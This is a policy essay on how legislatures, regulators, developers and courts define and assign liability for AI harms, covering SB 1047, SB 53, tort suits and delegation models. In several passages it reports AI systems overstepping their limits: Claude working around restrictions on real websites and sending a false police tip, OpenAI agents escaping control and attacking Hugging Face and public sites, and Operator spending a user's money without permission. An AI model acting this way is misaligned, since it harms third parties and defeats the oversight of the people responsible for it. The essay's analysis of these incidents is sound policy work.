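California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most capable models, would have given the state more control over what developers had to do. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected to an early plan for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It argued that the science was too new for detailed instructions and that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It wanted the law to focus on holding developers responsible if their carelessness led to one. OpenAI opposed the bill the following month, arguing that the federal government should regulate national security risks from AI.

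Legislators abandoned the division but kept a Board of Frontier Models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year, with the board's approval, to update which models the law covered, among other things. The bill itself defined "critical harm", so the objection to officials choosing the harms was weaker than the objection to officials choosing the precautions. The definition included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which courts would have had to interpret. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. He vetoed the bill that September.

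SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies much more on developers. Legislators defined catastrophic risk, but each large developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, publishes them in a framework and must then follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. CSIS finds that New York and Illinois have passed laws with a similar core, and that the state bills that succeeded were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

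This approach lets precautions improve without a new statute, but it also penalises developers for making stricter promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 30 days and another promises only "appropriate" testing. If both test for ten days, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem because it would have required a developer's protocol to meet a duty of reasonable care, whatever the developer promised.

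OpenAI's two frameworks may show the effect. In the older one, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches a critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the newer one, which OpenAI designates as its framework under SB 53, the company says it will not deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the sections on risk levels and safety measures contain no similar promise. OpenAI (2026) presents the older document as the foundation of its approach and as the place for practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, the attorney general would therefore have a harder case than if the promise were in the newer framework. The state could still sue over a materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

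### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois legislators considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), that would have given developers' documents even more legal weight. It would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm would also have had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

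To qualify for the protection under the version of the bill introduced in February 2026, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It loses the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol must describe the developer's thresholds, but no official has to approve them, and the bill sets no minimum. Developers can also qualify by accepting the EU's code or by letting a federal agency evaluate their models.

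Suppose a developer sets a lax threshold for biological weapons, follows its protocol exactly, and releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 150 people. The families would have to prove that the developer was reckless, meaning roughly that it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. It would not be enough to prove that a careful company would have set a stricter threshold. If the attack killed 60 people and seriously injured nobody else, the shield would not apply, because the harm would be too small to be "critical". The families could then sue for ordinary carelessness, so a developer could have more protection after the worse disaster.

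The case for the bill is that a developer might publish more about its risks if families could not use every admission against it in court. A liability shield could have that effect if an independent reviewer first had to judge the developer's protocol adequate. Illinois has since approved a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, according to CSIS.

### When a model reaches the threshold

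A safety framework matters most when it constrains the developer. On September 1, 2026, less than four weeks after its first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI deserves some credit for applying its most serious label to its own product. It also accepted about 20% in added computing overhead from its new monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

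But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were good enough to release Astra. It had expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, yet it was still rewriting it in mid-August, after warning the public about Astra. A company that sets its own safety standard and judges whether it has met it may be right, but outsiders can't be sure, especially when failing would delay an important product. Economists model this kind of delegation as a trade-off between what the developer knows and how far its interests differ from the public's.

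Competition can also change what a developer is willing to promise. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place quickly enough, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy of making safety commitments that applied regardless of what its rivals did. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

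OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but the clause still means that one careless company can affect what the others treat as acceptable.

Anthropic accepts the argument that a law could bind every developer at once. In its current policy, still listed as the latest version on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), the company says the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of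 a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, is a useful test of whether developers see harms first and judge them well. The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

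In July, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little or no police time. Anthropic's description seems fair when judged by the damage done. Philadelphia police nonetheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's account that month.

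Anthropic described what the actions had done, while the police objected to how long a false report had gone undisclosed. A police force has good reason to care about such a delay even when the tip is harmless, because the next one might name an innocent person. SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident would probably not have covered the tip, so the police depended on Anthropic to notice it and decide it was worth reporting.

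The episode also weakens the argument that developers know first. Anthropic had the records of what Claude had done, but that does not mean it had read them. The police had the tip but could not easily have known that an AI had sent it. A duty to report such actions within a few days of discovery would have shortened only the delay after Anthropic discovered them. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to shorten the delay before that.

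### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's usage limits led to a much larger dispute with the US Defense Department. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". After the talks failed, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the department.

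Anthropic could argue that laws lag behind technology, so a use may be lawful only because legislators have not considered it yet. A company is also normally free to decide what it will sell, and the department can look for another supplier. The department also had a serious argument. It answers to an elected president and to Congress, which can forbid a weapon or a type of surveillance by law. If a supplier can rule out lawful uses, a private company gains some control over military policy that no voter gave it.

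Anthropic challenged the department's action in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk covered by the law. The court found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering a further appeal.

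The appeals court did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are harmful, and it did not order Anthropic to drop either limit. But the designation makes it expensive for a developer to define harm more strictly than the government does. A defence contractor that has to avoid Claude in its military work may find it simpler to use another company's model for all its work.

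## The case for the courts

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days after his trip. In fact he had to apply beforehand, so the airline refused to pay. Moffatt sued, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline was responsible for its chatbot's advice. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) lists the case among early examples of harm from autonomous AI.

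Moffatt did not need a statute about chatbots or an official willing to take up his complaint. Injured people can start a lawsuit themselves under legal doctrines that predate computers, even if a chatbot hurts them in a way that no legislator, official or developer imagined.

Courts also work from evidence about injuries that have already happened. The injured person's lawyers can make a company hand over its internal research, and each side can cross-examine the other's experts. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the state's case against Meta, cites a 2022 company presentation estimating that 7.4% of teenagers on Instagram were using the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. Legislators debating a bill on compulsive use would rarely see such a figure.

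### Three legal definitions of harm

Most of these lawsuits rely on *tort law*, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Three tort doctrines matter most for AI, and each defines harm differently.

*Negligence* is carelessness that injures someone. The person suing must show that the company had a duty to take care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused an injury the law recognises. Bodily injury and damaged property clearly qualify. American courts are more reluctant to compensate distress without physical injury, so a teenager who lost only her friends would have a weak claim.

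*Design defect* concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the flattering chatbot, that could be the same chatbot without the flattery. California has two other tests, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once a family shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater. But this doctrine applies only to products, and Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service.

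*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community. The New Mexico court quotes a traditional example in which polluting a stream is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of water, but becomes one if it kills the fish that everybody has a right to catch. The usual remedy is *abatement*, an order to stop the nuisance and clean it up. A judge can issue the order before any damage occurs if the damage is highly probable. In the chatbot case, the unhappiness of the 5,000 teenagers might count only as private injuries, unless a state could show that it also burdened schools or clinics.

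### The Hand formula

The best-known definition of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of taking precautions (B). A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

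B < P × L

If a precaution would remove only part of the risk, B must be less than the expected harm it would prevent.

For each user of the flattering chatbot, the probability of harm (P) is 1 in 200 and the loss if harm occurs (L) is $2,000, so the expected harm is $10. Removing the feature would prevent 80% of that, or $8, and would cost the user $6 in lost benefit. Across one million users, removing it would prevent $8 million in harm at a cost of $6 million, so the company was careless to keep it.

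This resembles the FTC's cost-benefit analysis, but the injured person chooses which precaution to put before the court. Suppose the harm to each teenager were worth only $1,000. Removing the feature would then cost $6 million and prevent $4 million of harm, so the company would not have to remove it. But stopping the flattery after an hour's conversation would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm, and the company would still be careless for not doing that. Jurors rarely see the formula. Judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, which they can answer without assigning a dollar value to a friendship.

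A company that knows the formula may still keep the feature if it expects few people to sue. In the table, the assumed cost of removing the feature is the full $6 million in lost revenue. Under negligence, a company that removes it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining $2 million of harm. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was.

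| Share of harmed teenagers who win | Keep the feature | Remove it, under negligence | Remove it, under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.0 million | $6.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 70% | $7.0 million | $6.0 million | $7.4 million |
| 50% | $5.0 million | $6.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 1% | $0.1 million | $6.0 million | $6.02 million |

Under negligence, the company has a financial reason to remove the feature only if more than 60% of the harmed teenagers win. Under strict liability the threshold is 75%, but more teenagers would probably win because they would not have to prove carelessness. Few families would hire a lawyer over $2,000, so the share who win could be close to the one in the bottom row. A class action or a suit by an attorney general could raise it.

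### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out four conditions that determine when lawsuits control a risk better than regulation.

Liability makes more sense when companies understand the risks of their products better than officials do, because companies can then choose their own precautions and pay damages if they choose badly. AI developers usually do understand their products better, which favours liability for AI. The case is weaker for harms that can be found only by comparing several companies.

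**Whether the company can pay.** A large developer can easily pay for the harm done by the flattering chatbot, but regulation is better for risks of harm that would exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $50 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If a $200 million safeguard would remove the risk, the developer would be negligent under the Hand test not to adopt it, yet the safeguard would cost four times what the developer could expect to save.

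Companies often escape lawsuits when each loss is small or its cause is hard to trace. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, an amount hardly worth suing over. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes further obstacles. Even an AI system's designers may be unable to explain its decisions, contracts limit what customers can recover, and a company can blame the person who was supposed to supervise the system. Chatbots are a partial exception, because they usually leave a written record of the conversation.

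Liability is ordinarily cheaper to run than regulation, because a lawsuit costs money only when somebody sues, while regulation costs money even when nothing goes wrong. But New Mexico's case against Meta took two trials and more than 21,000 pages of transcript, a lot of effort to decide what one company owes one state.

Liability therefore seems best suited to serious, traceable injuries caused by a company that can afford to pay. The death of a child after months of recorded conversations fits that description better than most AI harms.

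### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long and sometimes sexual conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Orlando let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The judge held that Character.AI was a product, at least for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling gave other families a way around the usual treatment of software as a service. It left open whether the design was defective and whether the design had caused Sewell's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,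 so no jury will decide either question in that case.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Besides negligence and failure to warn, they alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence, partly by making it agree with and validate users. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. That allegation matters under the Hand formula because a company that knows a particular user is in danger can no longer rely on the low average risk. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

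*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closer than *Garcia* to raising the question of whether flattery is itself a defect. A complaint and a denial cannot settle that question. The family has most clearly influenced the definition of harm through SB 1119, the statute named after Adam.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

Courts have gone further in cases about social media. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The first trial, before a jury in Santa Fe, concerned misleading statements under the state's consumer protection law. The jury deliberated for a single day, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). On March 24, 2026, it found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

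The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if properly informed. The jury therefore defined the harm as being misled into using a risky product, so a teenager could count as a violation without ever having been depressed.

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. That verdict concerned how the products' design affected one person.

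New Mexico's second trial was over whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a judge could make a factory stop its emissions but not close it. On August 6, the judge adopted the comparison and ruled against Meta. In the ruling, the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children were the pollution. The harm was public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Fortune (2026) calculated that this brought the state's total to about $942 million.

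The order also covers chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its safety tools, yet according to the judge it "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed. The judge considered such misuse foreseeable and ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18. The court did not need a legislature to name that behaviour first. But the order applies only in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing the new measures, and it plans to appeal, as PBS reported.

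### The states' settlement with Meta

A much larger case, brought against Meta by dozens of states, ended without a ruling on harm. The states alleged that Meta made deceptive safety claims, used unfair features that cause compulsive use, and illegally collected children's data. The trial began in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and the parties announced a settlement eight days later. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains.

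The settlement works much like a statutory list of harms. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must hide the number of likes from them and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. But the states did not have to prove that any of these features was harmful, and Meta maintained that it had acted lawfully. Under the legal standard in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), a judge approves such a settlement if it is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and does not violate the law.

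New Mexico's judge had refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because restricting Meta alone might damage it unfairly while its rivals kept the features. The judge thought that kind of regulation belonged to the legislative or executive branch. The settlement uses money to address a similar problem. Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and each pays a similar sum. The states could thus extend the definition of harm to companies outside the case, but only if those companies agree. Meta's obligations expire after ten years.

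The two cases also led to different limits on social media use, even though both outcomes came in the same month and involved the same company. New Mexico's order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The settlement's default limit is two hours a day.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the break-in "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had told the office that it had lost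 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta's theory would define harm more broadly than SB 53's reporting rule, which covers a loss of control only after a death or injury. He treats the danger itself as a harm, along with the expense to everyone who has to guard against it. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the announcement of the case by the California Attorney General's office, objected that the public would "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

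OpenAI could respond that a break-in at one company is a private injury, like the landowners' loss of water. Bonta's best answer is that OpenAI's agents also attacked public websites, widely used code and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI could also argue that legislators chose a narrow definition in SB 53 and that a court should not widen it. The state's other claim, that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, avoids both disputes and may be easier to prove. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported both claims, which are still allegations. No court has adopted Bonta's definition.

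### Precedent, proof and expertise

Companies can usually prevent an unfavourable precedent by paying to settle. Character Technologies settled before trial, and Meta settled with the states in the second week of trial. Meta also settled with a Kentucky school district whose case was meant to test the claims of many others. Lawyers for the schools said 1,200 districts were still waiting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*. A company can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win, which tilts the published rulings in its favour.

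Still, settling one case does not end the others. As EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out, the states' deal does not directly affect thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. Earlier rulings also survive a settlement. Another family can cite the decision that Character.AI is a product, although a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

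Causation is a harder problem. In New Mexico, the state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish causation. The judge accepted Ward's analysis and thought Meta's experts had ignored too much of the other evidence. Meta also pointed out that other companies and conditions contribute to the crisis. The judge considered it enough that Meta was a substantial cause, though the fund is smaller to reflect Meta's market share.

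Ward's figures would not be enough to prove an individual case. Ward attributed 21% of mental health problems among New Mexico children to social media. Without other evidence, the chance that social media caused a particular child's problem would therefore be about 21%, well below the "more likely than not" that a civil claim normally requires. A state could win hundreds of millions of dollars on evidence that would be too weak for any one child's lawsuit. Families need more specific evidence, such as a chat log or a sudden change after a product's release. Even then, a chatbot may have worsened a depression that had already begun. The New Mexico judge held that a company takes its victims as it finds them, so vulnerability is no defence once a family proves that the product made things worse.

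Judges also lack technical expertise, and a ruling about one product can set bad incentives for others. But they decide complicated medical and engineering cases by listening to rival experts. The New Mexico judge also showed some awareness of the limits of a court's role. The state had proposed that young teenagers without identification go before a judge to establish their age. The court rejected that as unworkable and noted that Australia, Britain and the EU had dealt with the issue through their legislatures.

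### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make it easier to sue over disasters. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that building the most powerful models is an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting or storing explosives. If such a model caused a catastrophe, its developer would be strictly liable. Victims would still have to show that the model caused their losses, but not that the developer was careless or the design defective. The institute thinks carelessness and defects are impossible to prove when the evidence is "locked inside" a few companies.

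The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It counts harm "per event or over any 12-month period", which partly corrects SB 53's restriction to a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, the 52 deaths in a year would still fall short of the 100-death threshold, though two a week would meet it.

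The bill would apply only to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that releases its model's weights, the files needed to run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions. The bill would also bar developers from shifting their liability to smaller companies by contract. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or recklessness, which makes the bill nearly the opposite of the Illinois liability shield.

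Economists point out that strict liability gives developers a reason to take precautions, because a careless developer should expect to pay damages more often than a careful one, even though both would owe the same amount for the same harm. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to ask whether it should release a model at all when no available precaution makes it safe enough.

It does not solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay. The developer with $50 billion would still lose at most $50 billion in a $1 trillion disaster, whatever the victims had to prove. The institute warns that one failure could cause damage "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Its bill would let victims collect the full amount from any developer in the chain, which helps if one is bankrupt and another is rich. But none of the main provisions it lists requires developers to carry insurance,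 which the United States has required of nuclear reactor operators since 1957.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests making companies pay for near misses. Suppose the Hugging Face break-in cost its victims $5 million, and a court found that the same carelessness had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the full expected harm, while the developer could still pay. The $200 million safeguard would then cost far less than the damages. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, which here would be $45 million. The court would also need a credible estimate of the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

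## Who knows enough and who can keep up

Courts, legislators, officials and even developers have to define harms from products that they only partly understand and that keep changing. A simple economic model helps to weigh what a decider knows, and how often it can revise a definition, against the decider's own interests.

### Uncertainty and bias

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model of delegation in 1977. As *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes it, a *principal* hands a decision to an *agent* who knows more but wants something different. To benefit from the agent's knowledge, the principal has to give the agent some freedom, which the agent can use to tilt the decision toward what it wants. Here the principal is the legislature, and the agent is an official or a developer.

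Suppose definitions of chatbot harm lie on a scale from very lax to very strict, and one point on the scale is right. The model measures the cost of a wrong definition as the square of its distance from that point, so missing by 4 costs 16, while missing by 2 costs only 4. A decider can miss through ignorance, which is as likely to make the definition too strict as too lax, or through bias, which always pushes it the same way. Honest mistakes in the two directions cancel out on average, which leaves

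expected loss = uncertainty + bias²

where uncertainty is the variance of the honest mistakes, meaning their average squared size.

In an example with invented figures, expected loss is uncertainty plus the square of bias. The legislature has an uncertainty of 9 and no bias, so its expected loss is 9. The official has an uncertainty of 4 and a bias of 1, for a loss of 5. The developer has an uncertainty of 1 and a bias of 3, for a loss of 10. The official is therefore the best choice, and the developer is the worst even though it knows the most.

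This ranking depends heavily on the official's bias. An attorney general who wants to please donors or run for governor might have a bias of 2.5, which would raise the loss to 10.25 and make the legislature the best choice. The official and the legislature produce equal losses when the official's bias is about 2.2.

In the model, the legislature has no bias because the right definition is, by assumption, the one legislators would choose if they knew everything. Voters might disagree with that choice. A legislature that answers to campaign donors could also be biased, and a bias of 2 would raise its loss from 9 to 13.

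### Adding lag

A definition can also become wrong after it is written. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) model what happens when a fixed statute's effects shift as the world changes. They find that delegating to an agency with some discretion can reduce the resulting swings.

In the invented example, suppose the right definition moves every year by a random amount with a variance of 2, in no predictable direction. An unrevised definition then has an extra expected loss of 2 after one year and 4 after two. Over a revision cycle of T years, the extra loss rises steadily from 0 to 2T, so it averages T.

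| Decider | Uncertainty | Bias squared | Loss without lag | Years between revisions | Loss with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Official | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Developer | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.25 | 10.25 |

Lag raises the legislature's loss the most. The official with a bias of 2.5 now does better than the legislature, with a loss of 12.25 against 13, but the developer's loss is lower than either.

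On these figures, the developer gains little from being fast, because squared bias accounts for 9 of its total loss of 10.25. If outside auditors could reduce its bias from 3 to 2, its loss would fall to 5.25, the lowest of the three.

### Limits on an official's choices

A legislature can write part of the definition and delegate the rest. Suppose legislators want to limit how long a child can talk to a chatbot in one session. They think the right limit is between 0 and 60 minutes, with every value equally likely. An official can find out the right limit but would always set it 20 minutes too high.

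If legislators pick the middle value, 30 minutes, their expected loss is 300. If they let the official choose any limit, the loss is 20 squared, or 400, so they would do better to decide for themselves. But they could also cap the official's choice at 40 minutes. When the right limit is below 20 minutes, the official still sets a limit that is 20 minutes too high. When the right limit is above 20, the official chooses 40, the middle of the remaining range. The expected loss falls to about 222, lower than under either alternative.

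The best cap falls as the official's bias grows. With a bias of 10 minutes, the best cap is 50 minutes. With a bias of 30 minutes, it is 30 minutes, which is what legislators would have chosen without help. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that letting the agent choose within a range works best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

Legislators often cannot predict which way a future official will lean. Laussel and Long (2019) study this problem for voters who must give power to a politician whose preferences they don't know. They find that the best arrangement has both a floor and a cap. The range between them should be wider when the state of the world is more uncertain, and narrower when the politician's preferences are more uncertain.

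Both kinds of uncertainty are large for AI, and they favor opposite choices. California's AB 1709 resembles a floor and a cap. The attorney general can add to the list of features that legislators named, but probably only features that lead to compulsive use.

### What the model leaves out

In Holmström's model, the agent already knows the answer, but an attorney general has to pay for studies and read them. Ball and Gao add this step, which changes the advice in two ways. First, an official with very little freedom has little reason to do the research. Second, a legislature can encourage research by ruling out the choice an official would make without learning anything. Under some assumptions about the cost of research, the legislature does better with a slightly biased official than with an unbiased one, because it can then make staying uninformed unpleasant for the official with less harm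 to its own interests.

Bubb and Warren, in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, use a similar idea to explain why presidents appoint agency heads with more extreme views than their own. Such people work harder to gather information, and the president can have someone more moderate review their decisions. An attorney general who strongly opposes chatbots might therefore be useful, as long as someone else reviews the regulations.

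The model also assumes that revising requirements has no downside. *Rule versus Discretion*, by Montagnes and Wolton, points out that companies may invest less if they expect the requirements to change. For example, a developer might hesitate to spend six months building a session timer if the rule requiring it might change. The paper finds that a fixed rule can sometimes beat delegation even to an unbiased agent, because companies know what to expect.

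Some of the standard conclusions depend on the smooth scale. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that when only a few states of the world are possible, a slightly less biased agent is not always better for the principal. Many AI questions look more like this. For example, a feature either causes compulsive use or doesn't. Flattery and biological weapons also don't belong on the same scale, so a legislature might sensibly delegate decisions about one and not the other.

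### Which decisions legislators keep

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Members weigh the burden of writing detailed policy themselves against the risk that an agency will pursue its own goals, and they care above all about re-election. So their decision to delegate doesn't depend only on who would write the best definition.

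Their examples are airline safety and tax. Airline safety is technical, and members of Congress get little credit for safe flights and plenty of blame for crashes, so they are happy to leave it to an agency. Tax law is technical too, but it lets members give valuable favours to particular industries. Only three of the 136 major provisions in a 1969 tax act delegated substantive power to the executive. Across 257 important laws passed since the Second World War, the House committee on the armed services delegated the most. Congress delegated less, and attached more conditions, when the president came from the other party.

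This theory fits California's SB 1119 well. Protecting children from chatbots is popular, and a legislator who writes the list of forbidden behaviours can take credit for every item. The theory fits SB 53 less well, because legislators kept control of the computing threshold and the definition of a reportable incident, even though both are closer to airline safety. One explanation is that SB 53 affects a few rich, well-organised companies, which may prefer lobbying the legislature to dealing with an unpredictable regulator.

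Epstein and O'Halloran also doubt that legislators can make up for a lack of expertise by supervising an agency afterwards. Legislators who lacked the time or knowledge to make a decision are unlikely to have it when they review the agency's.

### Expertise and resources

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) compares legislatures, agencies and courts as regulators of AI. He thinks legislatures should set the goals because they have the best claim to speak for the public, but he thinks they know too little to write the details. Only committee members hear the experts who testify, and lobbyists supply much of the other technical information. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time it advised for hearings, votes and meetings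 with constituents. Professional staff can narrow the gap in knowledge. For example, the committee analyses of SB 1119 described research on sycophancy that few members would have read.

Agencies are better placed because they can hire specialists who work on one subject all year. They can also investigate independently and act before anyone is hurt. But Scherer warns that this advantage may shrink when a technology is new. At first, the people developing it may be the only ones who can judge its risks, and private companies will pay a premium to hire them. Expertise also goes out of date quickly, so someone who understood the AI of ten years ago may be a poor judge of today's.

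Courts are good at finding out what happened in one case but worse at judging a technology as a whole. Jurors see the person a product injured but not the thousands it helped, and Scherer thinks they tend to overestimate unfamiliar risks. A rich litigant can usually find a qualified expert to support almost any claim. This description fits an ordinary injury case better than New Mexico's suit against Meta, in which the judge considered estimates for all the children in the state.

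An official's expertise costs money. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to publish an audit report, which the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected to bring "major" costs every year. The committee could not say how many companies the bill would cover. There were more than 100 companion chatbot apps worldwide by one estimate, and new ones kept appearing.

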